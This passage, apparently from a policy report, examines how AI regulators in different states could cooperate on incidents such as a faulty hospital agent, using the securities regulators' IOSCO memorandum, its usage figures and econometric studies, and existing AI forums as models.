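In the hospital incident, A's authority should lead the containment, because the engineers who can correct the fault are in A. But A may want to protect its company, so the agreement should let C take over if A has done nothing within, say, 48 hours. C should lead the enforcement case against the developer, in line with the Eurojust presumption, because the injured patient and the damaged records are in C. B's authority should have the logs preserved before anybody questions the developer. A and C could then interview the engineers together, once they had settled whether A might prosecute any of them.

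As in the earlier example, suppose that A has California's law and that C and D have the EU's. Their powers to stop the agent differ:

| State | What its authority could order |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing directly; its emergency office only receives reports, though its attorney general might ask a court to act |
| B | The cloud provider to stop hosting the agent, if B's law covers such companies |
| C | The developer to correct the agent or withdraw it from C's market |
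| D | The same in D's market, if it can show a risk there |

An order from B could stop the agent everywhere, so B should issue one only if the developer refuses to act and more patients are in danger. C and D could start by issuing identical, narrower orders on the same day that suspend only the agent's ability to change records. Because nobody in D has been harmed, D's authority would need C's analysis of the logs to justify its order.

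Neither C nor D should lift its order until the agent passes an agreed test in A. If D accepted the developer's assurances first, as the Philippines accepted xAI's, C would lose much of its leverage, because the developer could tell C's hospitals that another regulator had found the agent safe.

Suppose C then decides to fine the developer €6 million for the agent's inaccuracy, and D chooses €2 million for the same defect. A fines the developer the maximum of $1 million for failing to report. A's fine should stand in full, because the developer broke a separate duty to A. The other two overlap. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities are to take account of fines that other member states have imposed for the same infringement. D might therefore reduce its fine to €1 million, since C has already punished the defect and nobody in D was hurt. D shouldn't drop the fine altogether, because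 a developer would then pay nothing extra for selling an untested agent in a second country.

If C and D also make the developer give up its fees, each should take only what its own hospitals paid. D should give credit for C's fine only after the developer has paid it. Otherwise the developer could agree to a fine in C, claim the credit in D, and never pay C. Griffiths warns that fines are hard to recover from foreign companies with no assets in the country. C could refuse to let the agent back on sale until the developer paid, and D could do the same on C's behalf.

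## Measuring whether the cooperation works

States have little reason to copy the securities system unless it helps regulators do their job. IOSCO's published figures, which go back to 2003, are good evidence that regulators use its agreements heavily, but almost no evidence of what regulators gain from them. Roger Silvers, an accounting professor at the University of Utah and a former SEC economist, has measured whether the MMoU changed what regulators and investors do, but his method depends on a debatable assumption about why regulators joined when they did.

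### IOSCO's figures

The MMoU had eight signatories in its first year, by IOSCO's count. In February 2026 IOSCO put the number at 131. Exchanges of information under the agreement grew much faster than that:

| Year | Exchanges | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 56 | |
| 2006 | 526 | 111% |
| 2016 | 3,330 | 20% |
| 2017 | 4,803 | 44% |
| 2021 | 5,532 | 4% |
| 2024 | 6,359 | 5% |

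The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from Silvers (2021), *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*, and the others from IOSCO's own publications. Some of the early growth was automatic, because each new member could write to all the existing ones. Membership has barely changed since 2022, so the recent growth of about 5 per cent a year comes mostly from members using the system a little more. The jump between 2016 and 2017 is suspiciously large for one year. IOSCO may have changed what it counted, or signatories may have reported more completely.

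IOSCO's published growth rates are worth recalculating before quoting. In its release for the MMoU's twentieth anniversary, IOSCO described the rise from 56 exchanges in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021 as "almost 100-fold in eight years". The period was 18 years, so average growth was 29 per cent a year, not the 78 per cent that eight years would imply. The release also calls the 2021 total "requests" in one paragraph and "exchanges" in another, so it is unclear whether the total includes unanswered requests. IOSCO's annual report for 2024 lists 125 ordinary members that had signed and seven that had not, which makes 132, but gives the total as 129.

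The grand total is more reliable. IOSCO says signatories had made about 63,000 exchanges by the end of 2024. If use grew steadily between the years in the table, the total would be about 62,000. IOSCO does not appear to have published a figure for 2025.

### What the figures leave out

A few regulators send many of the requests. In 2016 France sent 374, the United States 360 and Britain 329, together 32 per cent of the total from more than 100 members. IOSCO still collects the data to identify its largest users, but its annual report for 2024 doesn't name them. The 130 signatories that year formed 8,385 possible pairs and made 6,359 exchanges, so at least 2,026 pairs exchanged nothing. The real number is probably much higher, since the busiest pairs made many exchanges.

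The totals also give every exchange equal weight, so a reply that names the owner of a secret account counts the same as one that explains why the bank has no records. A poor first answer may raise the total if the requesting authority has to write again. As with response times, IOSCO does not publish how often signatories refuse or how many exchanges led to a penalty.

The figures also cannot include requests that regulators never sent. A regulator that expects no useful answer may not ask, and this may be one reason IOSCO found information sharing on crypto-assets "relatively limited". To judge the system by its use, an outsider would need to know how many investigations required foreign evidence, and nobody collects that number.

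### Comparing countries that joined at different times

Economists can avoid some of these problems by looking for effects outside the system, such as more SEC cases or more foreign investment. Silvers wrote or co-wrote the four main studies. In *Outsourcing and third-party relationships*, a 2021 letter to the Financial Stability Board, Silvers urged financial supervisors to learn from securities regulators and cited two of the studies as evidence.

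All four use the fact that regulators joined at different times. Singapore's regulator signed the MMoU in 2005, Denmark's in 2006 and Switzerland's in 2010. Singapore could therefore use the agreement with Denmark from 2006, but with Switzerland only from 2010. If Singaporean investment in Danish shares grew faster after 2006 than investment in Swiss shares, the agreement may explain the difference.

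Investment could also have risen because Denmark's economy was booming or because Singaporeans had more money to invest. In his study of cross-border investment, Silvers removed such influences with an equation that, in simplified form, reads:

log of expected investment<sub>ijt</sub> = β × link<sub>ijt</sub> + pair<sub>ij</sub> + investor<sub>it</sub> + destination<sub>jt</sub> + other controls

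Here *i* is the investing country, *j* the country that receives the money, and *t* the year. The link equals 1 once both regulators have signed and 0 before that. The pair term controls for anything permanent about the two countries, such as the distance between them. The investor term controls for whatever affected all investment out of country *i* that year, and the destination term for whatever affected all investment into country *j*. The coefficient β is the effect of the link after these controls. Silvers estimated it at 0.105, which means about 11 per cent more investment, because e<sup>0.105</sup> is about 1.11.

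### More SEC cases against foreign companies

*Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators* (Silvers, 2020) is the study closest to the MMoU's purpose. It examines enforcement against foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States. The SEC polices these companies, but their managers and files are usually abroad. The sample covers 1,652 companies from 59 countries between 1995 and 2010. The SEC took enforcement action in 173 of the 14,592 firm-years (one firm-year is one company observed for one year). Most of the cases involved insider trading or false accounts.

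The SEC acted in 0.63 per cent of firm-years when the company's home regulator had not yet applied to join the MMoU, and in 1.92 per cent when it had. Some of this rise probably had other causes. The annual figures total 28 actions in the seven years to 2001 and 145 in the nine years from 2002, a period when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts and the SEC's budget grew. After Silvers controlled for the year and for permanent differences between countries, the odds of SEC action were still 2.18 times as high once the home regulator had applied.

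The SEC seldom acts against any given company, so even a doubling of the odds is a small absolute change. In a version of the test that measures this change directly, the MMoU added 0.84 percentage points to the chance of action in a given year, or roughly 50 extra cases across the whole sample in nine years. That would be a real gain for an agency with a few dozen staff on international cases, but it doesn't show how much misconduct went unpunished.

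Silvers also counted each country as linked from the date its regulator applied, and admission took 14 months on average. His estimate therefore includes a period when the regulator could not yet use the MMoU, as well as the effects of any legal changes the country made to qualify.

Silvers reported in *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes*, a summary of an early draft, that older, two-party memoranda made no discernible difference to enforcement. In the published version, a first memorandum with the SEC still made no measurable difference, but a second was associated with about three times the odds of SEC action. Silvers had to drop both from his stricter tests because few countries signed new memoranda in the years studied. These data can't settle whether one agreement among many regulators works better than separate agreements between pairs.

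### What investors did

The same study looked at the cost of trading shares. Dealers sell shares for slightly more than they pay for them, and they widen this gap, called the bid-ask spread, when they fear that the person on the other side knows something they don't. A narrower spread therefore suggests that they worry less about insider trading. For shares that trade outside the company's home country, the spread shrank by 18 to 35 per cent, compared with shares that trade only at home, once the home and foreign regulators had both joined the MMoU.

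According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Influence of Cross-Border Cooperation on Equity Market Liquidity*, an earlier draft of Silvers's study drew on more than 1.1 million quarterly observations from 59 markets. Trading costs also fell by 7 to 13 per cent for purely domestic shares when their country joined the MMoU. Evidence from abroad is unlikely to explain all of that fall. Silvers attributed it partly to improvements that countries may have made to qualify, so the effects of joining are hard to separate from those of legal reform at home.

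*Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, including Silvers, 2020) tracked mutual funds' investments in foreign companies. Some of these companies list their shares both at home and in the United States, which makes them answerable to the SEC. After a company's home regulator signed the MMoU, foreign investment in such companies rose by $110 billion relative to companies from the same country without an American listing. A draft of the paper, described in Chicago Booth Review's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit* (2018), covered 1,232 funds in 65 countries with $2.2 trillion of investments. In that draft, funds outside the United States increased their holdings of these companies by 7 per cent, and American funds by 2 per cent.

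Two details make it more likely that funds were responding to the SEC's greater reach abroad. Foreign ownership rose for depositary receipts (certificates that trade in the United States and represent foreign shares) registered with the SEC, but not for unregistered ones. The shift was also stronger after the US Supreme Court limited foreign investors' right to sue in American courts, when those investors needed a regulator more. A general preference for foreign shares would not easily explain either pattern.

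Lang and colleagues found that funds were moving money between companies in the same country, with no net increase in investment there. Silvers reached a different conclusion in his 2021 study of cross-border investment, which used International Monetary Fund data on shareholdings between 88 investing countries and 203 destinations from 2001 to 2017. He argued that the earlier paper could not detect a net change because it had no way to control for a country becoming more or less attractive to investors.

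The gain of 11 per cent was uneven:

- It was 5 per cent between countries close to each other and 15 per cent between distant ones, where investors know less about local companies.
- Countries that restrict foreign investment by law saw no gain, while others saw 14 per cent.
- Investment between developed markets rose by 13.5 per cent, but countries with small stock markets did not attract significantly more money from anyone.

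The last result matters for politicians such as Escudero, who hoped that joining would bring foreign money to the Philippines. Silvers also put the total effect at about $1.8 trillion, but that is probably too high because he multiplied 11 per cent by all cross-border shareholdings, including those between countries that had not yet both joined. He notes that the gain is relative, so in some cases investors may only have withdrawn less than they otherwise would have.

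In the fourth study, Hayes and Silvers examined more than $12 trillion of cross-border company takeovers between 1994 and 2020, with buyers in 80 countries and targets in 98. They looked at several forms of cooperation together: the MMoU, two-party memoranda, the Hague Conventions and the national units that trace suspicious payments. The value of deals rose with cooperation, although the size of the increase depended on the statistical method. The increase came where there had been few deals before, while deal value fell slightly between countries that already did the most business with each other. Because the study combines several forms of cooperation, it is weaker evidence for the MMoU than for cooperation in general.

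Hayes and Silvers also found that cooperation raised the market value of foreign companies listed in the United States only when they had substantial assets there. Investors apparently found the SEC's threats more credible when it could seize assets. The CFTC faced the same limit with Nahas in 1983, when it could reach only the art he had in the United States. An AI authority would have to expect cooperation to have less effect on a developer with no office, customers or money in its country.

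### Were the joining dates random?

The studies are most reliable if the date a regulator joined was unrelated to what investors or the SEC would have done anyway. Silvers makes a reasonable case that this was nearly true. The September 2001 attacks prompted the MMoU, which neither investors nor companies had asked for. Each applicant joined once it had fixed its secrecy laws and IOSCO's examiners had time to review it. No regulator could control when its future partners would join.

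Silvers also tested the timing in the investment study. About 78 per cent of the increase came in the year in which both regulators had signed, and investment showed no obvious trend before that. He also shuffled the joining dates among countries at random 1,000 times and recalculated the effect each time. The shuffled dates produced a larger effect than the real ones in only 32 cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but this test can't rule out other changes that coincided with the MMoU.

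There were several such changes. A country that repeals bank secrecy to satisfy IOSCO also makes fraud harder at home. The investment study mostly removes this problem, because a reform that reassures all foreign investors equally is captured by the destination term. The enforcement study cannot do the same, because every company in a country became subject to the MMoU on the same date.

Some governments may also have joined to attract investment, as Escudero argued. India's rule on foreign investors creates a different difficulty. When a country's regulator signed the MMoU, investors from that country could gain permission to buy Indian shares, even if the two regulators never exchanged a document. If other countries had similar rules, some of the 11 per cent reflects access to markets rather than cooperation.

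Comparisons of this kind also have a known flaw. Once Denmark has joined, the standard method may use it as a comparison when Switzerland joins later. If Denmark is still gaining from its own membership, Switzerland's gain looks too small, and in bad cases a real benefit can look like a loss. Econometricians worked out the size of this problem mostly after 2018. It probably had little effect on the investment study, where nearly all the gain came at once and then levelled off. The enforcement study has only 173 actions, too few to show with much confidence how the effect developed.

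Silvers wrote or co-wrote all four papers, which use the same joining dates and make the same assumption about them. An error in that assumption would affect all four, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be. The tests also cannot show whether wrongdoers moved elsewhere. Silvers warned the Financial Stability Board that staying outside a cooperative network becomes more valuable as the network grows, because people who want to avoid oversight look for the remaining gaps.

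Joining the MMoU, together with the legal reforms it required, probably made the SEC more active abroad and investors more confident. It is uncertain how much of this came from the exchange of evidence. The studies measure what regulators and investors did over years, so they are of little help to an authority that needs to know whether a warning will arrive within days.

### What an AI agreement could measure

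An AI agreement could collect better evidence from the start, because its members would know which failures they feared. Four measures would cover most of those failures.

Members should measure the time from an event to a foreign notice by recording when the harm began, when the developer knew, when the first authority knew and when each foreign authority heard. They could then tell slow detection from slow warning. They should publish the slowest case as well as the typical one, because the longest delays put people at the most risk. A notice should count only if it identifies the system and explains how to make it safe. Otherwise an official could meet the requirement with a one-line email.

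One measure would be the share of requests for which the requested authority secured the evidence before it was deleted, even if it delivered the files months later. Each request should therefore include the date on which the evidence will be deleted. Authorities should also report requests they abandoned because the logs had already been deleted, since leaving those out would raise the score by excluding the worst failures.

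Members could record refusals by reason, and the EMMoU's four grounds for refusal, along with lack of legal power and failure to reply, would make a good starting list. The requesting and requested authorities should report each request separately, because an authority that sends two pages out of 200 may regard the request as answered. Members could publish yearly totals for each state without case details.

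The number of **repeat incidents with the same cause** is the measure closest to the purpose of cooperation, and the hardest to collect. Somebody has to decide whether failures in different countries share a cause, and no public body now has that task. Members would count only repeats that happened late enough for a warning about the earlier incident to have arrived. A fall in the number might also mean that companies had stopped reporting, so an independent team should check a sample against hospital records, insurance claims and the press.

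Serious incidents are too rare to show whether an agreement is improving, but drills would supply more data. The agreement's secretariat could send each member a mock request several times a year, including at night and at weekends, and time the replies. These drills would reveal problems such as a contact number that nobody answers, though not how a state would behave when it had a company to protect.

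Before they sign, members should also start recording how long foreign evidence takes to arrive. Apart from well-documented cases such as Santa Fe, nobody knows how long it typically took before the MMoU, so nobody can say how much faster it arrives now. If more states applied than the examiners could handle at once, the secretariat could draw lots to decide whom to examine first. Joining dates would then be at least partly random, and researchers would not have to argue later about whether they were. With only a few dozen members, though, researchers could detect only large effects.

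### A scorecard for the four-state case

The hospital incident shows how these measures would work. Suppose C's authority asks B for the logs and A for the developer's internal test results, and A refuses on grounds of national interest. In one version, the four states have today's reporting laws and the EMMoU's deadlines, and B takes all the time it is allowed. Nobody warns D, and on 12 March the same fault damages records at two hospitals there. In the other, the states have a rule on preserving data and a duty to warn like the one for disease outbreaks, and D's hospitals disconnect the agent on 7 March.

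| Measure | Today's laws and the EMMoU's deadlines | Duty to warn and preservation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 2 | 2 |
| Days from the failure in C to a notice in D | No notice | 5 |
| Days from the failure in C until B hears of it | 17 | 5 |
| Days of requested logs secured before deletion | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Requests refused | 1 of 2 (national interest) | 1 of 2 (national interest) |
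| Repeat incidents with the same cause | 1 | 0 |

IOSCO's method of counting would give the same result for both versions, since C sends two requests in each. The refusal occurs in both versions because neither rule changes A's right to withhold the test results.

C's authority spent three of the five days before D's notice assessing the incident and notifying the central body. To get a faster warning next time, the members would gain most from shortening that stage, perhaps by letting C send a provisional notice before finishing its assessment.

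One incident can't prove that the rules made the difference. C's hospitals might have been unusually quick to compare notes, and D's might have switched the agent off for other reasons. The members would need scores from many incidents and drills, including some from before they signed.

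## Choosing the forum and legal form for AI

AI authorities would need an agreement before they could measure their cooperation, and someone would have to decide who signs it and whether it is binding. Securities regulators cooperate under a non-binding memorandum between agencies, while binding rules between states require warnings about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents.

### Memorandum or treaty

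Carnegie's *Governing Global Economy Through Government Networks* (2000) called the memorandum of understanding the fastest-growing international legal instrument of the previous fifteen years. Agencies like it partly because it is quick. IOSCO's team drafted the MMoU in seven months, and regulators signed without waiting for parliaments. But many then needed new statutes before IOSCO would admit them, and the Philippine regulator has been waiting since 2003.

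Treaties can also take effect quickly after a crisis. The nuclear notification convention took effect in October 1986, six months after Chernobyl. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect in July 1957, nine months after states approved it and less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency. Just Security therefore exaggerates the delay when it warns against repeating the IAEA's "decade-long ratification arc."

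A treaty and a memorandum between regulators differ more in court. If State B's privacy statute forbids sending the hospital agent's logs abroad, a judge there will apply the statute and ignore the memorandum. A treaty might change the result, depending on B's constitution. In some countries a ratified treaty overrides an ordinary statute, while in others, including Britain, it has no such effect until parliament passes a law to implement it. IOSCO avoided the problem by making regulators get their secrecy laws changed before joining.

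Even a binding treaty leaves judges some freedom. The Swiss Supreme Court refused the SEC's first Santa Fe request although a treaty was in force. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court let American judges order French companies to produce evidence directly, despite the Hague Evidence Convention and the French blocking law.

A treaty has a clear advantage for evidence that contains Europeans' personal data. Under the GDPR, a binding agreement between public authorities can serve as the legal safeguard for a transfer without further permission. A non-binding arrangement, such as the one ESMA and IOSCO drafted, needs a data protection authority's approval.

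New governments can abandon either a treaty or a memorandum, though a treaty usually makes them wait. The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization and had to give a year's notice. A regulator can leave the MMoU on 30 days' notice, and a new agency head can answer fewer requests without leaving. But politicians pay less attention to agencies' memoranda. The SEC and its Chinese counterpart both stayed in the MMoU throughout their dispute over audit papers.

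Rivals can join a memorandum more easily than a treaty. The securities regulators of mainland China and Taiwan both belong to IOSCO's Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding (MMoU), although Beijing does not accept Taiwan as a state and would oppose its joining a treaty. This matters for AI because logs or computing equipment may be in Taiwan. Rival states can still make binding promises on a narrow subject. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. The agreement took effect the day they signed it.

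A treaty can commit a whole state, but a memorandum covers only the agencies that sign it, so the MMoU did not extend to most of the foreign authorities that helped in the Goldman Sachs case.

Memoranda and treaties suit different parts of the response to an AI incident. A memorandum is good enough for exchanging evidence, because regulators will want to revise the detailed procedures, and each has a reason to help others whose help it may need later. The duty to warn belongs in a treaty, which could be very short. A warning may hurt the sales and prestige of the developer's home state, so an official who wants to send one may face a minister who would prefer silence. A legal duty gives that official something to cite.

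### The dispute over regulator networks

Scholars disagree about how much agencies can achieve by working together directly. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, argued that networks of regulators, judges and legislators were already helping to govern the world without a world government. Officials in these networks cannot give one another orders, so they rely on information, persuasion and reputation, which she calls soft power. Once persuaded, each can use the full legal powers of their office at home, which is hard power. For example, a foreign regulator may persuade the SEC to help, and the SEC then subpoenas an American bank.

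Slaughter drew on the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who had studied securities, antitrust and environmental agencies and found that networks spread rules from stronger states to weaker ones. One securities regulator told him that the SEC's contacts abroad passed on a "regulatory gospel". If a foreign agency lacked the powers the SEC wanted in a partner, the SEC generally asked it to get them through legislation.

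Raustiala also argued that a regulatory network, like a telephone network, becomes more useful to each member as it grows, because each regulator has more agencies that can answer its requests. He thought the resulting similarity between national rules could make formal treaties easier later, so he saw networks as a complement to treaties.

Slaughter believed that networks could police themselves by making reputation matter and setting clear conditions for joining and staying. But she acknowledged that she could not support her claims systematically. Nobody had good evidence of how far national rules had converged, or of whether networks had caused that convergence.

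Verdier (2009) replied that networks solve relatively simple problems and tend to fail at harder ones, an argument he summarised in Opinio Juris' *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). Regulators answer to politicians, courts and industries at home, so they cannot pursue the best global policy for its own sake. They also have little to bargain with, since a securities regulator cannot offer a concession on farm tariffs to win one on accounting. So when a rule would help some countries and hurt others, members weaken it or accept what the most powerful states want. They can later stop complying, because the network cannot monitor or punish them.

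Verdier's main example was the Basel Committee, a network of bank supervisors. Its 1988 accord raised the capital that banks hold against losses, but banks gradually persuaded their national regulators to apply it more loosely. He accepted that networks do well where states want the same thing, as in securities fraud cases among developed markets. But powerful states resorted to pressure when dealing with offshore financial centres that attracted business through light regulation.

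*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) defends networks against their critics. It argues that states ignore treaties too, so critics should compare networks with treaties rather than with perfect compliance. It adds that large treaty organisations often become slow and inactive, and that there is nothing wrong with an institution that only helps people who already want to cooperate.

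The reply also concedes that the regulators' networks did very little during the 2008 financial crisis. IOSCO gave "anodyne speeches" and promised to study the matter, while political leaders coordinated the response through the G20. A network that is good at exchanging evidence may therefore be useless in an emergency if its members have not decided beforehand who will do what.

### Testing the theories on securities

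Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, explains why the MMoU succeeded. In his account, an international financial standard needs strong support from regulators, the financial industry or the governments of the great powers, and the other two groups must at least tolerate it. The MMoU met this test easily:

- Regulators gained evidence and an argument for asking their legislatures for more powers, and they could still refuse politically sensitive requests.
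- Banks could hardly lobby in favour of fraud, and regulators rarely took formal action against the largest firms anyway.
- The great powers were the heaviest users. In its 2010 financial year, the SEC sent 605 requests and answered 457.

The SEC asked other regulators for help about four times for every three times it helped them. It did both often enough that it would have lost a great deal if they had stopped cooperating, and they had a similar reason to keep the SEC cooperating.

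The slow growth of the EMMoU supports Verdier. It brought together regulators who already knew one another and had worked under the MMoU for 15 years, so trust and expertise should have helped it spread at least as quickly as the MMoU. It spread more slowly, probably because of privacy objections at home and because regulators could keep using the MMoU. Both reasons concern interests. Access to Chinese audit papers is further evidence, since the threat of delisting apparently did more to secure it than membership in the network.

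Slaughter better explains day-to-day cooperation, where personal relationships between regulators matter. Networks can also help officials win arguments at home. When IOSCO announced the MMoU, it expected regulators to ask their governments for the legal changes the agreement required (Mondo Visione, *IOSCO Strengthens International Cooperation*). South Korea and Uruguay made such changes before IOSCO had any penalties.

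Van der Heijden and Schalk (2019), in *Network Relationships and Standard Adoption*, followed 109 securities regulators from 2002 to 2015 and found that adoption of the MMoU was contagious among them. This fits Slaughter's account, since officials may copy colleagues they trust. Contagion would also happen without trust, because signing becomes more useful once a regulator's usual partners have signed.

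The evidence that large markets rewarded membership is weaker. India and Hong Kong tied some market access to cooperation, but the Philippine legislature kept bank secrecy despite the prospect of foreign money. Market rewards probably helped most where legislators had no strong reason to refuse.

### Whose interests would align on AI

AI authorities would want an agreement for the same reasons securities regulators do, but the AI industry's position is different. In an insider dealing case, the suspect is often a trader rather than the bank that holds the records, while in an AI incident the company with the best evidence may also be the suspect. The few companies that make the most capable models would gain from filing one form instead of several and from hearing quickly about attacks on their rivals, but they have much less reason to welcome foreign demands for their test results.

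The United States and China would also gain less. American companies supply many of the leading models used in the rest of the world, so American authorities would probably receive far more requests for evidence than they sent. Chinese authorities would be in a similar position for Chinese models. Neither country would have the rough balance between requests sent and received that kept the SEC interested.

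Governments' interests are closest on theft of model weights, fraud and other crimes committed with AI tools, because the developer's home government wants the culprits caught as much as anyone does. The hospital incident is harder because the developer may be at fault. An agreement could therefore start with a short list of incidents and add to it, but its members should have the full set of investigative powers from the start, because lengthening the list is easier than asking every legislature for new powers twice.

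### The forums that exist

Several bodies could host an AI incident agreement, but by late 2026 none had both a mandate to handle incidents and members able to compel companies to produce evidence.

| Forum | Members | Mandate | Legal powers | Work on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AI safety institutes' network, under its new name) | Founded by bodies from nine countries and the EU; China was not among them | Develop and compare methods of testing AI | None as a network | Joint tests of models, but no duty to report |
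| OECD common reporting framework | The OECD has 38 member states; others can use the framework | Make incident reports comparable | None; voluntary | A set of 29 criteria for describing an incident |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7, with support from other governments | Voluntary code for developers of advanced AI | None | The code asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents |
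| Council of Europe AI convention | Open to states outside Europe; signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds those that ratify, once five have done so, including three Council of Europe members | Parties exchange information on significant effects, with no deadline |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | Discussion, informed by a separate scientific panel | None | No reporting or warning system |
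| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Promote beneficial, safe and fair AI | A founding agreement between states | None specified in its main purposes |
| Memoranda between institutes, such as the Anglo-American one of 2024 | Usually two governments or institutes | Joint testing and research | Non-binding | Exchange of information about risks |
| US–China talks on AI | The two governments | Discussion of AI risks | None | The 2024 talks produced no duty to warn |

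According to the World Internet Conference, the two newest bodies held their founding events in July 2026, when the first UN Global Dialogue took place in Geneva and 29 countries signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. A chair's statement issued in Shanghai called for early warning, emergency response and international arrangements for managing crises, but did not create them.

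Governments take part in international meetings more readily than they exchange information. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that more than half had reasonably stable arrangements for joining international bodies and aligning standards, while fewer than 30 per cent had them for cross-border warnings, shared cases and joint exercises.

The institutes' network has the most relevant expertise. Its members have tested models together, and in February 2026 the network published points of agreement on automated testing. But it would make a poor regulator. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* explains that governments deliberately set up the institutes to give technical support. Developers let the institutes test models before release because the institutes cannot punish them, and an enforcement role would put that access at risk. Regulators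 that can punish developers often lack the expertise to use their powers well, and few formal channels connect them to the institutes.

The Council of Europe convention is the only option in the table that sets binding rules on how states govern AI. But its clause on exchanging information is too general for an emergency, and the convention does not set out how regulators should collect evidence for one another. The UN includes nearly every state, which is useful for agreeing on a duty to warn, but discussion among all its members would be too slow during an incident.

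AI authorities have no equivalent of IOSCO. Securities regulators had been meeting there for 19 years when they agreed on the MMoU, so they already had a secretariat, regular meetings and a set of common principles. A new association of AI regulators would be the best forum for an evidence-sharing agreement. The OECD could supply the report form, and the institutes could advise without signing, like IOSCO's affiliate members.

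### Proposals and objections

Just Security proposes a standing rapid response network of AI safety institutes, including China's, and agreements that would require governments to notify one another of AI incidents. A government that received a notice would have to respond as far as its own law allowed, and every signatory would accept a minimum response that all could manage. According to Just Security, states could put these agreements into effect within months without a new treaty body.

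This proposal combines the force of a treaty with the speed of a memorandum, which is difficult but possible. If the duty is legally binding on states, the agreement is a treaty under international law, whatever its title. Some governments, but not all, can make such agreements without a vote in parliament, as the United States did with the Soviet Union in 1971. The minimum response also needs to be specific. A duty to "respond within domestic capabilities" would require almost nothing of a state whose authority has no power over developers. A duty to confirm receipt and pass the warning to local users within 24 hours would require more, and nearly every state could meet it.

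Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that governments draft agreements before a crisis. Its example is an American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate, which was ready years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Each draft should set out the main obligations and include separate parts that negotiators can add or remove to suit the crisis. The MMoU is good evidence for this approach, since IOSCO had agreed most of its content by 1991.

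The weakness in Chatham House's proposal is that it would leave disputes over enforcement, cost and sovereignty until states have approved the agreement and brought it into force. Verdier expects networks to break down over these issues, and a crisis may make them worse. A government whose company has just caused the harm will be less willing to accept outside scrutiny than it was the year before. The drafters should at least settle the duty to warn before the agreement takes effect, and leave only penalties and budgets for later.

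Chatham House also proposes rapid response teams of technical experts, hosted by the institutes' network and starting with allies that already share intelligence. It thinks global forums that need consensus will probably be too slow. Just Security would include China from the beginning. A group of allies could exchange details of an unfixed weakness more safely, but it would have no established channel to the engineers behind a Chinese model. States can resolve much of this disagreement by sending a basic warning to everyone and technical details only to those they trust. Chatham House adds that private back-channels between decision-makers could help rivals in an emergency, as the Moscow–Washington hotline did after the Cuban missile crisis.

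The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, based its proposals on a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025. It recommends that international bodies:

- give countries guidance on using the OECD's reporting framework
- set up secure channels for incidents that affect several countries
- pay for help to countries that lack the staff or equipment to take part

The report also recommends that the institutes' network help write reporting standards that work across borders. Some participants objected that global standards would be hard to achieve because countries have different risk tolerances, resources and political situations. In response, the report proposes making national systems compatible but not identical. For instance, one country could count a near miss as a reportable incident while another left reporting voluntary, provided that both described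 near misses in the same way. According to the report, its recommendations had notable support in the discussions but do not represent a consensus.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) contains slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report gives anybody the ability to respond. Its members would benefit from longer deadlines, but the second warning is sound regardless. Requiring a short first notice, followed by a fuller report, would leave time for analysis. The forum also advises keeping voluntary exchanges separate from compulsory reports, so that a company does not accidentally trigger a reporting duty by sharing information about a threat with its peers.

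The most ambitious idea is an AI version of the IAEA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the world urgently needed something like it, according to Just Security. But the IAEA's inspectors mainly account for nuclear material, which is scarce and difficult to hide, while anyone can copy a model's weights onto a few disks. In Verdier's view, great powers also tend to resist strong central institutions because they have more influence when they can move an issue from one forum to another. An agency that only received warnings and passed them on would avoid most of these difficulties and would have done what State D needed.

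### An order of construction

States need not build the whole system at once, and the early steps require little new law.

A shared report form should come first. The OECD's 29 criteria are suitable for studying an incident afterwards but are too many for its first day. An initial report needs only the system and version, what went wrong, how to make the system safe, where else it is running, where the logs are, and when the provider will delete them. The form will work only if the authorities that already receive reports accept it in place of their own, which developers would probably support.

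Each state would then name a contact point that answers at any hour, as members of the Budapest Convention do for cybercrime. The office needs legal permission to send warnings abroad, which California's office does not appear to have, and enough authority to make other ministries act on a warning. It also needs practice, so AI authorities could run exercises like the multinational one the World Health Organization held in April 2026 to test how information and staff would move during an outbreak.

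Two-party agreements on evidence would follow. Each side must first have a law that lets it gather evidence for the other, including from cloud providers, and order a company to preserve data. Otherwise the two authorities could share little more than what they already have in their files. The SEC did not use one standard text for its early memoranda, but AI authorities should do so from the start so that they can merge the agreements later.

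Once enough authorities met the conditions for joining, they could replace these agreements with a multilateral memorandum that admits only screened applicants. They would need an association to run it, experienced staff to examine applicants, and an agreed list of incidents. They could start without the United States and China, since members could still exchange hospital records, logs from data centres on their own territory, and documents that developers must provide to sell there. But they could not compel a developer's engineers in California or Beijing to answer questions, so they should keep membership open to both countries.

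A tier with stronger powers should come last, once members have used the basic agreement long enough to know which powers they lack. It could cover compelled interviews, tests of a model in its home country and coordinated orders to suspend a faulty version. The tier would also need to offer members something in return, because the EMMoU shows how slowly regulators join when they can stay out without penalty. For example, members could accept one another's safety tests, which would save developers money and give them a reason to lobby for the tier.

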